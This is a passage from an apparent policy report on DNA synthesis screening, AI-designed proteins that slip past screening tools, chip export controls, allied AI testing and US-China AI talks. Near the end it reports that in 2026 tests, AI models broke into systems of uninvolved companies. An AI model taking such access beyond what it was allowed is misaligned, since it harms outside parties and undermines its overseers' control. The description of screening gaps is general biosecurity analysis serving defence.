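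The security benefit therefore depends mostly on whether suppliers also screen orders from their other customers. A company that sells to universities has to build a screening system anyway, and may find it simpler to screen every order than to work out who paid for each one. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will do this. But NTI points out that nothing requires them to, and that a company with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The White House says it wants the policy to encourage suppliers to screen all orders but gives no means of enforcing this.

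Closing this gap would take a statute. On 3 June 2026 a group of life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published an open letter asking for one, which appears in the biotechnology magazine GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Nextgov reported that the signers included Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic.

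The two executives benefit from checks at the DNA supplier, which make their own safeguards less critical and cost them nothing. Their argument is still good, because these checks also work against people who used an open-weight model or no AI at all.

Two bipartisan bills would respond to the letter's request. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on 29 January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector, and say that it aims to follow Trump's 2025 order while adding a concrete way to enforce it. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. NTI sees strengths in both and wants their sponsors to merge them into one law that would:

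- cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whoever the buyer is
- give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules and make it review them every two years
- authorise NIST to test screeners, including with AI-designed sequences

A statute would differ from NSTM-6 mainly in whom the government could punish. NSTM-6 works through the buyer's grant, so a supplier that ignores it loses some customers but breaks no law. A statute would place a legal duty on the supplier itself, and it would also be harder to undo.

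Both bills will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so NTI hopes for a law early in that Congress. The idea has unusually broad support. Franz (2026) argues in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* that it serves both economic and security interests, and major American suppliers have endorsed rules for the whole market. Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018, but most of the recent ones are reports, letters and bills that have not passed.

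### Can screening catch proteins designed by AI?

Screening software looks for sequences similar to known dangerous ones, but a protein toxin's harm depends mostly on its shape, and different sequences can fold into similar shapes. AI design programs can therefore produce a version of a toxin that the software doesn't recognize but that might still work.

A team led by Microsoft tested whether screening tools could detect dangerous proteins redesigned by AI, in a study that *Science* published in October 2025. The researchers used AI to produce more than 70,000 versions of 72 dangerous proteins on a computer and ran the sequences through four tools, which did not detect them reliably. The researchers warned the tools' developers before publishing, and the developers wrote updates. Afterwards the tools caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

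The team made none of these proteins, so it relied on predictions of which would function. NIST later tested the same approach in a laboratory with Microsoft and the supplier Twist Bioscience, using harmless proteins. NIST reports that the AI versions did not necessarily keep the original proteins' function, even though their predicted shapes were similar. This suggests that many of the designs in the *Science* study would have failed, and that an attacker would need to test a number of them.

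Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then tested whether the updated tools could recognise a redesigned protein from short fragments of its gene. They cut the genes for 5,505 dangerous proteins, nearly all of them AI redesigns, into about 700,000 fragments, and did the same with the genes for 1,036 harmless proteins. Without further changes, two of the four tools worked about as well on fragments of around 50 nucleotides as on whole genes. The third missed more as the fragments got shorter, and the fourth raised too many false alarms. Newer versions of the third and fourth tools did better.

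The researchers measured performance with a score called Matthews correlation coefficient, which penalises both missed threats and false alarms:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that the tool labels correctly, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of missed threats. A perfect tool scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. On a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a tool that labelled 90 per cent of each kind correctly would score 0.8, and one that labelled 75 per cent of each correctly would score 0.5. At 50 nucleotides, the four tools ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. A supplier might assume these products are equivalent, and the wide gap between them supports having NIST verify them.

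The conditions of the study favoured the tools. At least three of the four tools had already flagged each dangerous design when screening it as a whole gene. All the fragments of a gene arrived in a single order, and the researchers counted the gene as caught if a tool flagged any one of them. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell screening tools or DNA. However, the team describes the limits of its results plainly and shares the detailed data only with applicants approved by a biosecurity organisation.

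Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design programs improve. Current programs seem largely unable to make working proteins that barely resemble the originals. If future programs can, screening software will need to predict what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles, and no supplier can use such a method yet. This may be impossible for short fragments, because a short piece can belong to many harmless genes as well as a dangerous one. The supplier would then need other evidence, such as who the customer is and what else they have ordered.

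NIST has begun to measure how quickly the design programs are improving. In one project, it tested more than 30,000 AI-designed enzymes from seven models and found that models working from a protein's structure did best. In another, it measured about 40,000 designs and delivered the results in just over two months. With regular tests like these, suppliers could get a warning before the programs can produce dangerous designs that their screening software misses.

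Google DeepMind has suggested labelling AI designs when they are generated. Its proof of concept, SynthID Bio, puts a hidden watermark into AI-generated protein sequences and structures without harming their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. Watermarking is possible in principle because a protein can usually tolerate many small changes. When several options would work equally well, the design program can choose among them according to a secret pattern, which someone with the right key can later detect.

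A supplier that found a watermark would know which AI tool the sequence came from. That would be some reassurance if the tool's developer checks its users and refuses dangerous requests, and the developer might have records to consult if the order looked suspicious. The supplier could conclude nothing from a missing watermark, because natural sequences and designs from other programs don't have one. Someone who downloads an open tool can also remove the step that adds the watermark. The scheme would therefore be more useful for clearing honest customers quickly than for catching dishonest ones.

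### Orders divided among suppliers

A supplier can examine only the orders it receives. According to 王, Esvelt told *Science* that an attacker might buy short pieces from several companies and join them later. Lowering the minimum length for screening from 200 nucleotides to 50 helps, because each company then checks much smaller pieces. But a smaller piece is weaker evidence, and a company with one ambiguous fragment may reasonably decide it is harmless.

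Detecting dangerous DNA ordered in pieces from several suppliers would require someone to see those orders together. NSTM-6 might make that easier, since a verified screener serving many suppliers could in principle notice that pieces from different orders fit together. But customers would have to accept an outside organisation tracking their unpublished designs across companies, and drug developers in particular treat those designs as trade secrets. NIST is already planning to test secure ways of transferring sequences for screening.

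The eight-year records would help investigators trace an attack, and the prospect of being traced may deter some people. The records could also expose a failed attempt before a second one, but they do not stop the first order from shipping.

The funding organisation Sentinel Bio wants policies to make it hard for attackers to tell which suppliers might let an order through (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). But NSTM-6 relies on a public list of approved suppliers, because laboratories need to know where they may buy, and the list will also suggest which companies have not met the standard. Some of those companies will screen carefully anyway, but the best way to remove this problem is to make screening compulsory for all suppliers.

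Monrad and colleagues also set targets for 2030. They want more than 80 per cent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get. If companies reach those numbers, an attacker would still find some suppliers that don't screen, but would have to try more of them and risk being reported each time.

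### Rules outside the United States

The EU has proposed the strictest rules. Its draft biotechnology law, which the European Commission published in December 2025, would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. The table compares it with NSTM-6 and with British and New Zealand measures, and its details of the three foreign measures come from Mehta and Hopkins:

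| Place | Measure | Who must screen | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Buyers can lose their funding | Full force in October 2027 |
| EU | Biotechnology law | All suppliers in the EU market | Audits by member states; fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody | None | Published |
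| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers as well as public bodies | Left to regulators | Stalled |

Under the EU proposal, a supplier with worldwide revenue of €400 million could face a fine of up to €20 million, enough to make screening cheaper than ignoring the law. But each member state would enforce the rules itself, so a country with few biologists in its regulatory agencies might carry out weak audits.

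The British guidance covers screening of both sequences and customers and resembles the American guidance of 2023. It sets out a clear procedure, but careless suppliers can ignore it. New Zealand's bill would make screening compulsory, but it stalled because of disagreement over its provisions on genetically modified organisms in general. A separate screening bill would probably have been less controversial.

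China has no national policy on screening, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the industry consortium and say they follow its rules. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without announcing it. Many of the rest are in poorer countries whose governments have never considered screening.

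Mehta and Hopkins argue that American rules could reach many of these companies. Buyers in the United States make about 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and a foreign supplier that wants their business has to meet American requirements. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that rules for the American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide. That estimate makes most sense for a law covering every American buyer, and NSTM-6 covers fewer. A foreign company could also screen only its American orders.

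### Who pays for screening?

Checking a customer costs about £0.95 per order for DNA longer than 200 nucleotides, according to research cited in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*. A gene of 1,000 nucleotides often sells for $70 to $100, so the check adds one or two per cent to the price. For very short pieces, which may cost a few dollars each, the same check would add a much larger percentage. The new 50-nucleotide limit brings many of these cheap orders under the rules for the first time.

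The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes that some companies skip screening to save money, which puts those that pay for it at a disadvantage. Even a small cost matters when competitors can avoid it, which is part of why large suppliers want a law requiring screening.

Mehta and Hopkins warn that big companies can absorb the cost of complying with screening rules more easily than small ones and may shape the rules to suit themselves. A start-up with a cheaper way of making DNA might fail because it can't afford a team of reviewers. Independent screening services reduce this risk, because a small supplier can buy screening instead of building its own system. But nearly all of these services are American, so other governments may hesitate to require their suppliers to send customers' designs to a foreign service. Clear public standards from NIST would also help small suppliers.

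Some scientists question how much screening can achieve. Gronvall considers it necessary but points out that researchers can modify existing DNA in many ways without ordering new sequences. She would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help in a natural pandemic. Screening is cheap enough that governments can pay for both, but Esvelt, who supports the policy, expects it to create an enormous amount of work for university biosafety staff.

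The most immediate risk is a shortage of money at NIST. The agency has less than a year to write standards, build the list of dangerous sequences, verify screeners and begin testing suppliers. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* that the funding was uncertain. NIST was still revising its own test set for 50-nucleotide sequences in October 2026. If it has verified only one or two screeners by October 2027, federally funded laboratories may have to choose among a few suppliers, or the government will have to postpone the deadline again.

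## Can allies and rivals agree on common rules?

America's allies have adopted many of its chip controls, usually under pressure from Washington and with exceptions for their own companies. The United States and China have agreed in writing to discuss AI and to tell each other about incidents, but they have not agreed to any limits. They are more likely to agree on biological misuse than on chips, because each country would gain from the other's precautions. The existing treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors, so it is a weak basis for new rules.

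### Why one country's rules leak

The United States depends on other countries at almost every step of the supply chain. ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan build machines that American companies can't fully replace. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. Many of the newest data centres are in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, and anyone with an internet connection can download a Chinese open-weight model or order DNA from a supplier abroad. A rule that binds only Americans often shifts sales to foreign competitors.

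Even a rule that reaches foreign companies can fail if they don't know who their customers are. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights opened one of Huawei's AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC, which American rules had barred from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. The order had apparently come through another Chinese chip designer, Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. CSIS later estimated that TSMC had made more than two million of these chips, enough for about a million Ascend 910C processors, or five times as many as Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025.

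The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that keeps shared lists of sensitive goods, is the obvious place to agree on common controls. But it has struggled to add new technologies since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because it works by consensus and Russia is a member. The US government has therefore turned to smaller groups and deals with individual countries.

### Pressure on allies

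The main American legal tool is the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to products made abroad with certain American technology, software or machines. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some of these, so the rule covers almost every advanced chip. A related rule covers foreign products that contain more than a set share of American parts, usually 25 per cent, though Washington has lowered it to zero for some goods.

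The United States has combined this pressure with negotiation in its dealings with the Netherlands. After American lobbying, the Dutch government let an export licence lapse in 2019, so ASML has never shipped its most advanced machines to China. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict some less advanced equipment too, and both had new controls in force by September. In October Washington claimed authority over exports of two older ASML models to advanced Chinese chip factories. The Dutch government took back the decision in September 2024 by requiring its own licences for those models, which remained restricted, and ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington.

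The United States rewarded this kind of cooperation in December 2024, when it extended its export controls to much more foreign chipmaking equipment but exempted about 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. South Korea and Taiwan were not exempt. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix are especially exposed because their large factories in China need American equipment. In 2025 the United States replaced their open-ended permission to supply those factories with yearly approvals, which give it leverage at each renewal.

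In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government threatened to use the foreign direct product rule and tariffs against allies that sold China what American companies could not. The MATCH Act would write part of that threat into law. The bill would apply American controls directly to companies in countries that didn't adopt matching ones, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and the Dutch government has objected on ASML's behalf. The objection is partly commercial and partly about who decides Dutch trade policy. Such pressure works while American technology is hard to replace, but it also gives foreign companies a reason to develop or buy alternatives.

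Countries that host data centres have responded differently to American chip controls. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice before anyone re-exports American AI chips. Taiwan added Huawei to its own restricted list in June 2025. Singapore says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but in February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Singapore's approach may last longer than copying American rules, because lying to a supplier would still be a crime there if Washington changed its chip policy.

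### Chips in exchange for security

The Trump administration has also offered allies access to American technology. An executive order in July 2025 created a programme to export complete AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages that include chips, data storage, models, security measures and applications, and the government can support those it selects with loans and guarantees. The companies still need export licences. The administration signed technology agreements with the United Kingdom in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea in October. These were statements of intent, and the administration suspended the British one within three months over unrelated trade disputes.

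The largest deals are in the Gulf. In May 2025 Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. According to the Commerce Department, the UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones, protect the technology from diversion, and invest in American data centres at least as large as its own. American companies would run the data centres on the Abu Dhabi campus. In November 2025 the department allowed the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. The detailed terms have not been published.

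G42 had removed Huawei equipment and cut other Chinese ties before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024, but critics still worry about its earlier relationships in China. Smuggling seems the smaller danger, because somebody would notice if thousands of chips vanished from a campus run by American companies. Remote access is harder to police. If each chip in G42's allowance of 35,000 only matched a B200, their combined TPP would be 1.26 billion. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets its limit at 12 million, which a Chinese company would reach by renting one per cent of that allowance.

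Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that the region will build data centres anyway, and that Huawei would supply the chips. This argument is weak for now because Huawei can't make enough chips for China, but it will get stronger if Chinese production grows. The Gulf is also a risky place to put valuable computers, since the US war with Iran has already disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

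American industry groups worry about how these customers see new security requirements. In a September 2026 letter to Congress, reported by Roll Call, they argued that the proposed chip-tracking law would reinforce "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted". But Gulf buyers have accepted stricter terms than location checks, which suggests that they care more about getting Nvidia's best chips than about avoiding such requirements.

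### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department started Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to finished chips. On 15 November 2026 ten of its members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets up five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and technology security. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

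The Netherlands, which builds the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, did not sign the declaration. No other EU member signed it. Qatar and the UAE signed, but they matter mainly as buyers and investors.

It's also unclear how much money Pax Silica has. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm that Congress had approved any of this money or that the department had spent any. A Senate committee has asked for a strategy covering the initiative.

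Another project, the "Silicon Highway", would verify cargo records cryptographically and use AI to choose shipments for inspection, beginning in Panama. The State Department offered up to $50 million and gave applicants eight days in August to apply. The public listing showed total funding of $0. Bureaucracy Times says this discrepancy needs explaining but doesn't prove the money was missing. As of mid-November, the publication could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

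Checking cargo records could expose false customs declarations. But in the alleged $2.5 billion scheme, the servers reached their declared buyer with valid paperwork and then went to China, so a system like this would have to cover the second shipment too. The known smuggling routes run through Southeast Asia, so Panama is an odd place to start if chips are the priority.

### Testing models together

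Cooperation on testing has been less contentious, partly because it requires very little of the participants. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In their first joint exercise, institutes tested one of Meta's open-weight models on general knowledge, accuracy in summarising documents, and performance in several languages. Small differences in test setup changed the results, so two governments could test the same model and reach different conclusions.

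The second exercise, published in 2025, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English. An English-speaking institute would have trouble finding this alone, because automated translation and grading miss local meanings. A third exercise that summer tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

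This work gives the institutes shared methods and smaller countries expertise they couldn't afford to build, but it doesn't give the institutes power over model releases. The joint exercises mostly used open models that anyone could already download, and access to unreleased models still depends on each institute's agreements with developers. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and now describes its work as measurement and evaluation. China has had its own association for AI safety and development since February 2025 but is not a member of the network.

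### China's own priorities

Chinese and Western officials describe many of the same dangers. A Chinese cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. Both versions warn that AI could help people without expertise make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and the second also discusses losing control of advanced systems. The framework is guidance, and China's binding rules still concentrate on the content chatbots produce for the public.

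The framework also lists foreign export restrictions as a risk to AI safety, because they can disrupt the supply of chips and software. Washington considers those restrictions a safeguard, so governments could easily agree to a joint statement on "AI safety" while disagreeing about what the phrase includes.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, is stricter in some ways than American rules. It sorts biotechnology research by risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work, and they must get approval for high-risk work and register medium-risk work. Individuals may not buy or own listed equipment and biological agents. These rules apply regardless of who funds the work, whereas the American ban on dangerous research depends on public funding. But the Chinese law was written before chatbots could help with laboratory work, and officials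 decide how to enforce it with little outside scrutiny.

China wants to depend less on the United States for chips, even when it is allowed to buy them. In September 2025, its regulators told large technology companies to stop ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, some weeks after the dispute over alleged backdoors in the H20. Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China building its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

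China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of critical minerals. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets in products from hard drives to missiles, and produces nearly all of the gallium used in some specialised chips. It banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, one day after a round of American chip controls. In October 2025 it went further, adopting the American method of controlling exports by foreign companies. These companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the goods' value, and officials would decide case by case whether to license goods for making advanced chips.

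Beijing suspended the gallium ban and the October rule after a trade truce that autumn. In September 2026 the two presidents extended the truce by two months, and the White House was still trying to restore rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's control over minerals probably restrains American chip policy more than its diplomatic protests do, and it also explains why Pax Silica includes mines.

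### Containment or security?

The Chinese government sees all this as an effort to hold China back. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the declaration's signatories "an exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. It argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the members' companies of a market. The declaration does not name China, but its references to economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers are widely understood to be about China. Chow reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington has also objected to the wording of the American defence bill, saying it would "firmly reject" adding negative content about China.

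American officials reply that their restrictions are narrow and protect national security. Bessent said after the Shenzhen talks that the United States did not want to separate the two economies and that "we just need to de-risk". The H200 licences partly support this, since a government determined to deny China computing power wouldn't have offered them. But in September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that in advanced chips America must "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Chinese officials are right to read this as an aim to keep China behind, whatever the motive.

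### What Washington and Beijing have promised

The US and Chinese governments held one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and then no others for two years. In September 2026 their teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington and, by the Chinese account, told Trump that the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

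After the visit, both governments published nearly the same text, saying they would hold an AI dialogue about risks and benefits and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and called the technology "super intelligence", while China kept the usual name and promised the exchange "in November", as did Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Neither version limits any model, chip or weapon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

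Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI. In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump warned at the meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

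| Subject | What the two sides said | Form |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | They will exchange views on risks and benefits | Written statements by both, September |
| AI incidents | They will set up a communication channel | Written statements by both, September |
| Military crises | They will work on crisis communications and sign a memorandum | Written statements, September |
| Human control of AI | Xi urged both countries to ensure it | China's written account, November |
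| "Minimum guardrails" | They agreed to establish some, without defining them | Press reports, November |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent said the presidents had agreed on it | Television interview, November |

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the military agreement would work. Biden and Xi left a clearer record in November 2024, when both governments wrote that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more, but a Chinese official could deny it without contradicting anything his government has published.

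The incident channel could still be useful. During tests in 2026, American models broke into the systems of companies that weren't involved. If one had entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might have mistaken it for a US government attack, and a quick explanation could have prevented retaliation. Bessent wants each country to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its models is involved in a serious incident. But the governments have not said publicly what counts as serious, who would staff the channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

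A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Regular meetings between the officials who would use the channel might make such refusals less likely. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Is biology easier to agree on?

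The United States and China want opposite things on chips, since each processor that strengthens China's AI industry weakens the American lead. But an epidemic would threaten both countries, whoever started it, so neither government gains from letting a terrorist buy dangerous DNA. Neither would have to give up much computing power or trade to prevent it. In November 2023 both countries and 26 others signed the Bletchley Declaration, which singled out biotechnology and cybersecurity as areas of special concern.

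Distrust is the main obstacle to agreement between the United States and China. The two governments still accuse each other over the origins of Covid-19, and the State Department has repeatedly questioned whether China complies with the Biological Weapons Convention. The two countries also increasingly compete in biotechnology. The Pentagon lists BGI, a Chinese DNA supplier that says it screens orders, as a Chinese military company, which makes it an awkward partner for an American agency.

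The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its nearly 190 members, including the United States and China, from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. It also obliges them to stop anyone on their territory, including private groups, from doing so. But the treaty has no inspectors and only a handful of permanent staff. Members are supposed to report each year on their high-security laboratories and biodefence work, but only about half do. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate, but only after someone has allegedly used a biological weapon.

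The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then violated it by running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of declarations and visits to check compliance, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that the visits would expose drug companies' secrets without catching violators.

Biological weapons are harder for inspectors to detect than nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to make and which inspectors can measure. A biological weapon can start from one vial of a pathogen, and the equipment for growing it is also used to make vaccines. A laboratory could destroy the evidence before inspectors arrived. Design work done with AI leaves even less to find, because a model can design a genetic sequence on an ordinary rented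 server. Inspections might still deter a government from building a large arsenal, but they would be close to useless against a small group.

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust", but he gave few details. Software could compare trade records, scientific papers, satellite images and disease reports to identify sites worth asking about. It couldn't establish what happens inside a laboratory or what the scientists there intend, and China is unlikely to accept an accusation based on the output of an American model it can't inspect.

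Narrower agreements about private suppliers would be easier to verify. China and the United States could require their DNA companies to screen orders and customers, and let each other's officials place harmless test orders, as NIST plans to do in the United States. A supplier that filled a suspicious order would fail the test, and nobody would need to enter a military laboratory or hand over a secret. The two countries could also agree to test open-weight models for dangerous biological abilities before developers publish them. This would burden China more, because its companies lead in open models and use them to win customers abroad. Each government would also have to require tests that neither now requires.
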